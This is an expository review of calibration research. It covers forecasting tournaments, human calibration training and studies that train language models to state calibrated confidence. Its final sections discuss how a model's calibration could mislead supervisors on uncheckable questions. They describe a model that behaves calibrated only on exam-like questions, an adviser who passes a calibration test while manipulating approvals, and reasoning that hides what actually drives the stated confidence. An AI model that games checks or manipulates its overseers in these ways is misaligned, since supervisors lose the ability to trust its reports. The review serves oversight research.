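The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to see whether short-term accuracy is related to long-term forecasts. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. They answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, including the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

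*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments. A record of accuracy might settle such a disagreement if discussion can't.

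By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability they had assigned to what happened.

| Result achieved by AI | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
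|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but these are not four independent tests. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get them all wrong.

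Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million.

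In both fields, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI. An organisation that chose its AI forecasters by their record on climate technology would have picked the less accurate group.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued.

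The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so their accuracy gives little guidance on whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. There were only 38 questions, many of them easy, so individual accuracy scores are probably noisy, and the noise could hide a modest correlation.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that accuracy carries over to long-term questions. If the best short-term forecasters had all thought AI was dangerous, we would know what they believed, but not whether they were right. To test that, researchers need the same people's results on both short-term and long-term questions. They will get some in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves and the institute can compare forecasts over a few years with forecasts over eight.

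### Shorter tests of AI forecasting

Researchers could also collect results faster by asking more short-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It proposes using the results to decide how much weight to give each type of forecaster on longer-term questions, much as Cooke's model uses seed questions.

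The review draws on an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

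The researchers' improvement suggests that forecasters in a fast-moving field can learn from recent surprises, although the questions may have become easier to predict. It doesn't show that weights based on forecasts of test scores would suit a question about AI's effects in 2050. A forecaster could predict next year's scores well by extending a trend, but that method is little help in judging whether governments will control a technology that doesn't exist yet.

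In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' predictions of AI progress over time. The panel can show whether the same people stay accurate as the field changes, but it will take longer to show whether they are accurate about events decades away.

### Would calibration training help with distant questions?

None of the studies described so far trained people in calibration and then scored their forecasts of events decades away. Supporters of training can still argue that it should help, because it lowers confidence, and most people are overconfident while few are underconfident by as much.

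Supporters can add that the amount of evidence a person has matters more than how far away the event is. If so, practice on short-term questions that people know little about should also help them do better on long-term questions they know little about.

By the Brier score rule given earlier, a person who lowers every rating by 10 points will improve their score if they are overconfident by more than 5 points on average, even if they are underconfident on some questions.

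The objection is that nobody knows whether people are that overconfident about the distant future, or overconfident at all. The political experts in Tetlock's main study were overconfident, but their forecasts covered only a few years. In the small long-range study, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was typically only about 5 points, so a course that lowered confidence by 10 points would have little to correct. But the questions in that study were unusually easy, and people may be more overconfident on harder ones.

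The direction of error also varied by subject. Over 25 years, people's estimates were on average 6 points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for border changes. Becoming less sure about an unlikely event means raising its probability towards 50%, which would have reduced the average error on borders and increased it on nuclear weapons. It would also have helped the superforecasters who thought an AI gold medal in mathematics was very unlikely, but made them less accurate on the many unlikely events that did not happen.

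The objection has less force when people give ranges. Someone whose range for the price of hydrogen in 2050 is too narrow can widen it at both ends without knowing whether the price will be higher or lower than expected. Laboratory studies find overprecision so often that widening the range is probably good advice for distant quantities too. Choosing how much to widen it is much harder, because uncertainty usually grows with time, and a forecaster's errors on next year's price do not show how fast that uncertainty will grow.

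## Do language models carry learned calibration to new subjects and tasks?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much easier to test for transfer than people. Researchers can train one copy of a model, leave another unchanged, and give both thousands of questions on a subject that the training left out. The untrained copy is an almost perfect control, and the test avoids the boredom and dropout that can affect studies of people.

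In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and found that these predictions partly held up on new kinds of question. Two other studies also found that some of the calibration carried over to new subjects. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, and Kapoor and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on answers marked right or wrong.

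### Turning agreement into a probability

Without special training, language models tend to give similarly high confidence ratings whatever the question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, studied GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Before training, most of both models' confidence ratings were close to 85%, 90% or 95%.

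The researchers trained the models to report a signal that already existed but did not show in a single answer. A model that answers the same question several times may give different answers, and it is more often right when its answers agree. The researchers therefore put each question to the model ten times and counted how many answers matched the most common one. They then checked how often the most common answer was right across all the questions with the same level of agreement. In their illustration, if eight out of ten answers agree on a hard exam question, the common answer might be right only 35% of the time. The model would then learn to give that answer with a confidence of about 35%. In symbols, the confidence it learns to state is

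ĉ = a(s) + ε

where s is the share of answers that agree, a(s) is the observed accuracy at that level of agreement, and ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The random part discourages the model from memorising a handful of values. After training, the model has to answer only once to state its confidence.

The ideal trainee described earlier would learn something close to this, using agreement as the inner signal. But unlike people who receive performance feedback, the model gets a separate target for every question.

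But a given level of agreement doesn't correspond to the same accuracy in every subject, so a conversion from agreement to probability learned in one subject may be wrong in another. Using GPT-4.1-mini's agreement score directly as a probability gives an ECE of 0.29 on college-level exam questions and 0.27 on school mathematics, but only 0.08 on trivia.

### Results on the subjects in the training

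Steyvers and colleagues used three sets of training questions: MMLU-PRO (college-level exam questions, mostly with ten options), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge with short written answers). They trained some copies of each model on one set and others on all three.

When GPT-4.1-mini trained on mathematics alone, its ECE on new mathematics problems fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The starting figure implies that the model's average stated confidence was about 96%, while 21% of its answers were right. This figure is higher than the model's usual error because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, which tended to be easier. On the full set, the model's most common answer was right 46% of the time. If it was equally confident there, its ECE would have been about 0.50.

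Discrimination also improved, which rarely happened when people received feedback on their confidence. The AUC on mathematics rose from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.76. Accuracy stayed at 21%, so better answers can't explain the gain. The agreement score had an AUC of 0.80 on these problems, so a single confidence statement from the trained model was nearly as informative as ten separate answers.

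It is less clear that the model gained any self-knowledge. Before training, it gave nearly every answer one of three ratings, which produced many ties and pulled the AUC towards 0.5. Training spread the ratings out, so the model may only have started reporting information it already had. Even so, that would make little difference to someone using the ratings to decide which answers to check.

### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

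Steyvers and colleagues tested transfer on three sets of questions that the models had not trained on. TruthfulQA pairs a true statement with a popular false belief, MetaMedQA contains questions about how to diagnose or treat a described patient, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. The table shows results for the models that had trained on all three training sets.

| Model and test set | Share right | ECE | AUC |
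|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 80% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| Llama, MetaMedQA | 62% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| Llama, LegalBench | 56% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

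Calibration improved on medicine and law in both models, and much more in Llama. On TruthfulQA it got worse in both.

Discrimination improved in all six rows, but by less than in the trained subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's AUC rose by an average of 0.05 on the new sets, compared with 0.17 on new questions from the three training sets. Llama's rose by 0.07 on the new sets, mostly because of medicine, and by 0.15 on new questions from the training sets. After training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence removed only 7% of the uncertainty about whether its legal answers were right, and 13% for its medical answers.

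The new subjects were fairly close to the old ones. The models had already practised on health and law questions in MMLU-PRO, and all three test sets are multiple-choice, like MMLU-PRO. The tests differ more in difficulty and number of options. A random guess is right one time in ten on most MMLU-PRO questions and half the time on TruthfulQA.

Calibration looks different in an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, where GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.14 on medicine and only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, on TruthfulQA. The column heading, "uECE", suggests that this version counts every band of confidence equally, however few answers it contains. The revised version weights each band by its number of answers, as most researchers do, so its figures better show how wrong a typical confidence rating is.

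### Why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA

The models probably became underconfident on TruthfulQA because they had trained on questions they mostly got wrong. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, was right on 21% to 49% of the test questions from the three training sets. On TruthfulQA, it was right about 80% of the time and had not been very overconfident before the training.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but at least some of Llama's error must have been underconfidence. If all of it had been overconfidence, Llama's mean confidence would have equaled its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 82% plus 18 points, or 100%. Llama would then have claimed complete certainty on every question, and its AUC would have been 0.5, but it was 0.67. A version of Llama with broader training had the same ECE and an accuracy of 84%, so the same assumption would put its mean confidence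 at 102%, which is impossible.

If all of GPT-4.1-mini's error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was 96%. That is possible, but it is higher than the model can have averaged on these questions before training, and the training mostly taught it to state lower confidence. If all of its error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 60%.

Like the Canadian intelligence analysts, the models seem to have overcorrected. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities became less well calibrated, but they better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Llama's separated them about as well as before, so the training did Llama more harm than good on this subject.

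### From one subject to another

The copies trained on a single set provide a simpler test. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results when it trained on one set and answered questions from another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test set is | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Mathematics | Harder | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Trivia | Exam questions | Harder | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| Exam questions | Mathematics | Harder | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
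| Mathematics | Trivia | Easier | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Mathematics | Exam questions | Easier | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.62 |
| Exam questions | Trivia | Easier | 0.41 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.78 |

Calibration improved in every case, even though both the subject and the form of the answer changed. Exam questions call for a letter, mathematics problems for a whole number, and trivia questions for a few words. But more error remained after every move to a harder set than after any move to an easier one. The same was true of Llama, whose remaining error ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 on harder sets and from 0.08 to 0.20 on easier ones.

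This resembles the hard-easy effect in people, because the model's confidence doesn't fall far enough when questions get harder. Training on trivia also reduced GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy in mathematics from 21% to 6%, which contributed to the worst result.

The gains in discrimination were smaller and less regular. Training on mathematics greatly improved GPT-4.1-mini's calibration on trivia but made it slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This would look like clearly successful transfer if judged by ECE alone.

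### Choosing the surer of two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also tested confidence with a second task, in which the model saw two questions and had to pick the one it was more confident of answering correctly. A model that can accurately state "90%" for one question and "60%" for another should be able to do this easily. The researchers trained some copies of each model only on stating a probability, some only on choosing between questions, and some on both.

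The next table gives average AUCs for the three new subjects. For choosing, the AUC is the share of question pairs in which the model picked the question where its ten earlier answers agreed more.

| Training | GPT-4.1-mini, stating | GPT-4.1-mini, choosing | Llama, stating | Llama, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Stating only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Choosing only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
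| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Each kind of training helped with its own task on new subjects, but neither helped with the other task. Training on choosing between questions did little for the calibration of stated probabilities, which is less surprising because that training never required the model to give numbers.

One result may be an exception. Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence raised its score on medical questions from 0.66 to 0.74 when a choice counted as correct if the model then answered the chosen question correctly. Its average score on the other two subjects hardly changed, and Llama showed no gain like the one in medicine.

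Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned a separate routine for each task instead of one general way to estimate their own uncertainty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff similarly found that training people on choice questions did not help them give ranges. The models' failure to transfer is more striking because both of their tasks required the same information about the same kinds of question.

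The order of the steps may also have mattered. The model answered a question before stating its confidence as a probability, but it had to choose between two questions before answering either. It may have learned to judge answers it had already written, which would not help it choose.

Training on both tasks produced the best results for GPT-4.1-mini. It also improved Llama's stated confidence, but that copy of Llama was slightly worse at choosing between questions than the copy trained only on choosing. These results give some support to the idea that varied practice helps, which the studies of people never tested properly. But if the copies in the last row received both full sets of examples, they had roughly twice as much training, so some of the benefit may have come from the amount of training rather than its variety.

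### Practice on mathematics, tests on facts

A study by Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, involved a bigger change of subject. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems. The models have 7 billion and 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and write out their reasoning before they answer.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. A program checked each answer and rewarded correct ones. The model also received a reward equal to one minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. On average, this second reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.24 when its stated confidence is 60% and 0.33 when it is 90%.

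The method is distinctive in having the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with its success rate across attempts at that problem. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right. The results below use the second estimate and compare the trained model with a starting version that had learned only the reply format.

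| Model and test set | Share right after training | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
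| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

GPQA contains hard multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, so it is the closest of the three new sets to the training. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, whose answers a model mostly either remembers or doesn't.

Calibration improved on every new set, but for both models the remaining error was larger on sets where accuracy was lower. On SimpleQA, where 5% of the answers were right, average stated confidence was still about 35% for the smaller model and about 45% for the larger one.

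The smaller model's results on GPQA are a clear example of a confidence shift. Its ECE fell by more than three quarters, while its AUC did not change. The larger model's results on TriviaQA are the best evidence in the study that discrimination can carry over. After practising only on mathematics, the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better on trivia than on mathematics. Part of that gain may again have come from using more of the confidence scale, but a uniform lowering of confidence can't explain it.

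All the new test sets were harder than the mathematics, and the models started out overconfident on them. The calibration scores therefore can't show whether this training, like that of Steyvers and colleagues, would make a model underconfident on an easier subject.

### A model that always says 80%

Finlay and colleagues also trained models on the same mathematics problems with simplified versions of other methods. In one of these, CoCA-lite, the model gives its confidence only before it reasons. On mathematics, the larger model trained this way had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUC of only 0.508, which Finlay and colleagues say a model would get if it gave nearly the same probability every time.

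The model seems to have learned one probability that suited its practice problems, about 80%, and repeated it everywhere. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, where it got 61% right, 0.183 on TriviaQA (62%) and 0.756 on SimpleQA (5%). If all of this calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 80% on each of the three sets. The same figure fits its ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, where it got 83% right.

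The reward is probably the cause. When the model states its confidence before attempting a problem, every attempt at that problem has the same target, so the rewards for confidence differ little between attempts. The rewards for right answers differ more, which leaves the confidence rewards with little effect on training. Finlay and colleagues also saw the early estimates collapse to a few values in their own method, until they added a first stage of training that rewarded only the layout and the early estimate.

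Models rewarded only for correct answers, the more common kind of training, became more overconfident than the starting versions on all three new sets. The larger model's AUC fell to about 0.5 on each. Training a model to solve more problems can therefore damage its calibration on subjects the training did not cover.

The other methods that rewarded calibration after the answer also carried over to some extent. Finlay and colleagues re-ran the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), which asks the model for its confidence once, after the answer. On TriviaQA, the larger model trained this way had an ECE of 0.144 and an AUC of 0.808. The training improved its calibration, but on GPQA it got only 43% of answers right, compared with 54% for the starting version.

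The researchers also swapped the two targets, so that the early estimate had to predict whether one particular answer would be right and the later one had to match the success rate on the problem. With the targets swapped, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028) but clearly worse on the new sets, with an ECE of 0.529 instead of 0.296 on SimpleQA. In both models, the swap increased calibration error on all three new sets but had little consistent effect on discrimination. Two methods that produce similar calibration on the training subject can therefore produce very different calibration on other subjects.

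Finlay and colleagues report their main results without margins of error, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. They also used the same mathematics questions to choose the best version of each model and to report its score. This makes the mathematics results look slightly better than they should, but not the results on other subjects.

### Borrowing a correction

Developers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards, without changing the model itself. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) corrected confidence that models express in words, such as "probably" or "I believe". They used three small language models in place of human readers to rate how sure each answer sounded.

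The method starts with an estimate of confidence for each answer. The most successful estimate was the level of agreement among 20 answers to the same question. A formula then converts this estimate, μ, into a corrected probability, μ′:

logit(μ′) = w × logit(μ) + b

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The number b raises or lowers every estimate, and w widens or narrows the differences between them. Yeh and colleagues fitted both numbers on questions with known answers. Another model then rewrote the answer with phrases that conveyed the corrected probability.

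The researchers tested whether a correction carried over by fitting it on one set of questions and applying it to the others. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and this version of TruthfulQA asks for short answers from memory. The table shows the average reduction in a form of expected calibration error (ECE) across five models when agreement was the starting estimate.

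| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The corrections always helped, and those fitted on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA were almost interchangeable, even though one tests reading a passage and the other remembering facts. This was because the uncorrected agreement score was too high by an average of 33 points on both sets. On MMLU it was too high by 18 points, so a correction fitted there was too weak for the other two. Yeh and colleagues found that, in general, a borrowed correction came closest to matching a subject's own when the two subjects had similar bias.

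MMLU's own correction probably worked better on MMLU than the one borrowed from TruthfulQA, although the table shows a larger percentage reduction in error for the borrowed correction (62%, compared with 50%). The absolute changes that the researchers also report imply that the two percentages have different starting points, with an error of about 0.33 for the borrowed correction and 0.21 for MMLU's own. The remaining error was about 0.12 with the borrowed correction and 0.10 with MMLU's own.

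The formula can't improve discrimination as long as w is positive, but the rewritten answers separated right from wrong better than the originals. On MMLU, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.64 when the correction came from the same subject. That gain came from replacing the model's usual wording with a better signal, the agreement among 20 answers.

All three sets showed overconfidence at first, and Yeh and colleagues say that a correction taken from one subject works in another only if the bias has the same direction in both.

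### When a model's job changes

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job, such as translation, without considering its confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how this affects confidence measures calculated from a model's word probabilities or from the agreement among its answers. The paper covers six models, 12 measures and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage, and school mathematics.

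The researchers describe their results as changes in calibration, but their score measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. Discrimination got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in the other 104. About 40% of the changes were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict the direction of the change from the original model.

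The even split between gains and losses may partly result from how the researchers counted. For one model's translations, the score for average word probability rose by 0.209, while the score for average entropy fell by 0.208. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so the two scores should move in opposite directions unless someone reverses one of the scales. The nearly equal changes suggest that the researchers didn't, and that they counted much the same improvement once as a gain and once as a loss.

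The pattern is clearer for word probability on its own. Fine-tuning improved its discrimination in all six models on questions about a passage and in five of the six on translation, but worsened it in four of the six on mathematics. The changes were often large, so a company would be unwise to assume that its tests of a model's confidence still hold after further training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* does not cover confidence stated in words or numbers, so it doesn't show whether a model that has learned to state calibrated probabilities would still do so on a new task.

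## Would an AI system's calibration hold on questions its supervisors cannot check?

The researchers who tested language models on medicine, law and trivia had the answer to every question. People also want to use these models where nobody has the answers, for example to judge whether a huge computer program contains a hidden flaw or whether a new drug will still be safe after thirty years of use. A trustworthy confidence estimate, such as "60%", would be especially useful there, because the supervisor has few other ways to tell which answers to doubt.

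Calibration seems well suited to this problem because a supervisor can test it without understanding the answers. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 400 predictions about chemical reactions. Someone who knows no chemistry can have a laboratory run the reactions, then count how many predictions were right. A well-calibrated model would get about 320 right, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 16.

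But the supervisor still needs the laboratory. Where nothing like it exists, the supervisor has only the model's record on other questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 checkable questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right, then answers 1,000 uncheckable ones at the same confidence. On 300 of these, the texts it learned from agree on a wrong answer, which it repeats. If it gets 90% of the other 700 right, it gets 630 right in total. The supervisor would see 90% confidence whether the model got 900 or 630 right.

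### The case for optimism

An optimist can argue that models have an internal signal of whether an answer is right, that this signal works across subjects, and that training can connect it to the confidence models state. On this view, the connection will also hold on questions people cannot check, because the model's calculation does not depend on whether a human has the answer.

Researchers look for such a signal inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses a very simple probe. It finds a direction in the activations associated with correct answers, using only fifty labelled examples, then scores each new answer by how far its activations lie in that direction.

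It is less clear that one probe works for every kind of task. Marks and Tegmark found a direction that worked across different kinds of fact, but *Correctness Is a Direction* also cites later research in which probes carried over between similar tasks and failed on very different ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the signal appears earlier in the model's calculation for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. The instructions in the prompt also affected how well a probe generalised.

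*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds both general and subject-specific directions in the same model's activations. Shifting the activations along most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers more, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour correct answers less. A supervisor might therefore be able to read a general signal with a probe, even if the model does not rely on that signal when it answers.

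There is better evidence that training can connect a signal to stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that rewarding a model for correct answers and for stated confidence that scores well leads to accurate, calibrated answers. The proof covers only questions that a trainer can score.

Real models can also be poorly calibrated on questions like those they trained on. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast the news. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. A probe on the same model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, but both had an AUC of about 0.76. The model's stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones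 about as well as the probe did, but it was too high.

The way a supervisor asks for a confidence rating may make this worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal directions for accuracy and for stated confidence, on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. The score was 0.26 when the model solved problems and rated its confidence separately, and −0.63 when it did both together.

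Reading the signal directly with a probe does not prevent calibration from worsening on new questions. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on questions drawn from Al Jazeera, whose themes and format differed from those in training. The AUC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 and its ECE rose to 0.178. The probe's ECE was lower, at 0.140, but still three times its ECE on familiar questions. In the earlier signal model, this means that a given signal no longer corresponded to the same chance of being right.

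A model's confidence may give little warning of some errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines questions that depend on a definition the model has not received, as when a contract gives an ordinary word a special meaning. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence and agreement among ten answers each detected errors with an AUC of only about 0.62. For common words with new meanings, stated confidence scored 0.46, no better than guessing. Once the researchers supplied the definition, confidence flagged the remaining errors well. An uncheckable question may depend on a missing fact in the same way, and then neither the model's confidence nor the supervisor's own knowledge would give reason to doubt the answer.

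### How far the comparison with people goes

Trained models and trained people both tend to lower their confidence too little when questions get harder, and practice with one form of question may not help either group with another. The two have also become closer in how well they are calibrated. In live contests between people and models in *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), the people were less accurate but generally better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the best two of fifteen models and the one human tester all had Brier scores between 0.102 and 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

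Models can practice on far more questions than people can. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's most thoroughly trained participants answered 2,200 questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and trained a model on them. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times in fresh sessions, with no memory of its earlier answers, which is impossible with a person.

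More practice on checkable questions, however, does not make them representative of the questions supervisors cannot check. Chandak and colleagues started with about 745,000 candidate questions and kept 7% of them. They required each answer to be short, unambiguous and present word for word in a news article, and they discarded numerical answers. A question about whether a government's policy did more harm than good would not meet those requirements, no matter how many articles they used.

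A model may also behave differently on questions that look likely to be scored, even without any plan to deceive. Training rewards calibrated confidence only where there is an answer key, so a model that can distinguish exam-like questions from others may learn to be calibrated only on the exam-like ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers slight reassurance. On prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of the replies from each of six models did not mention being tested. But a model can respond to a feature of a question without mentioning it, and recognising a test is different from recognising which questions have known answers. A more direct experiment would give a model the same questions phrased as exam questions and as ordinary requests, then compare its calibration.

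The most serious difference may be that models learn from human writing, so they can learn human mistakes, and the usual signs of doubt may be missing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) generated three more answers to each question. All three repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. One of these six errors was about the historical origin of the ambulance. The samples are tiny, but they show how agreement between answers, which Steyvers and colleagues used as a training signal, can fail.

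Checking an answer with a different company's model may not reveal an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. Two of the three Claude models gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4.1 significantly more often than chance, and both they and GPT-4.1 were highly confident in those answers. All four models got six of the questions wrong. Faulty questions might explain some of these shared errors. An answer key exposes such errors on checkable questions. Without one, a supervisor who shares the models' misconception would accept the wrong answer and might use it as a label in further training.

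### Calibrated is not the same as informative or honest

Even if calibration carried over perfectly, it would not guarantee useful answers. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is well calibrated but unhelpful, and so is a model that always reports the base rate. Training can push models towards such safe but uninformative answers. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

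A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the subject. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) reviews proofs that some forecasting methods will pass the test whatever happens. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) traces this research to Foster and Vohra (1998), whose method chooses each forecast using past outcomes and some randomness. A supervisor who sees only the good record would not know that it depended on seeing earlier outcomes, which uncheckable questions do not provide.

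A good calibration record does not rule out manipulation either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses an expert who must pass a calibration test but also wants to influence a decision. Suppose an adviser correctly believes that 50 projects each have a 90% chance of being safe and another 50 each have a 50% chance. The supervisor approves any project with at least a 70% chance. An honest adviser would get 50 projects approved. An adviser who said "70%" for all 100 would get them all approved, and about 70 would prove safe, which matches the forecast. The dishonest adviser would have a worse Brier score than the honest one (0.21 compared with 0.17), but a supervisor who did not know that 0.17 was possible would have no reason to object.

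Some researchers nevertheless treat calibration as a form of honesty. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) first trains a model to report its internal confidence, estimated from how often its answers agree, then uses a small number of known answers to correct that confidence. The two stages can conflict. If a model's internal confidence is 90% but such answers are right only 70% of the time, it should report 70% to be calibrated, even though 90% would be the faithful report of its internal state.

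*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a measure of faithfulness:

F = 1 − Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)| / L

Here L is the number of sentences in a reply, dec(s) is how decisive sentence s sounds, and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in it. If a one-sentence reply sounds 90% sure and the internal confidence is 60%, F is 0.7. A supervisor can calculate F without an answer key, so it works on questions the supervisor cannot check. But it requires a good measure of internal confidence, and a model that is fully confident in a popular myth can still get a perfect score of 1 by stating it decisively.

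The model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the material their model used to make forecasts. The stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases, but in 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two ordinary attempts at the same question.

### Hiding the answers on purpose

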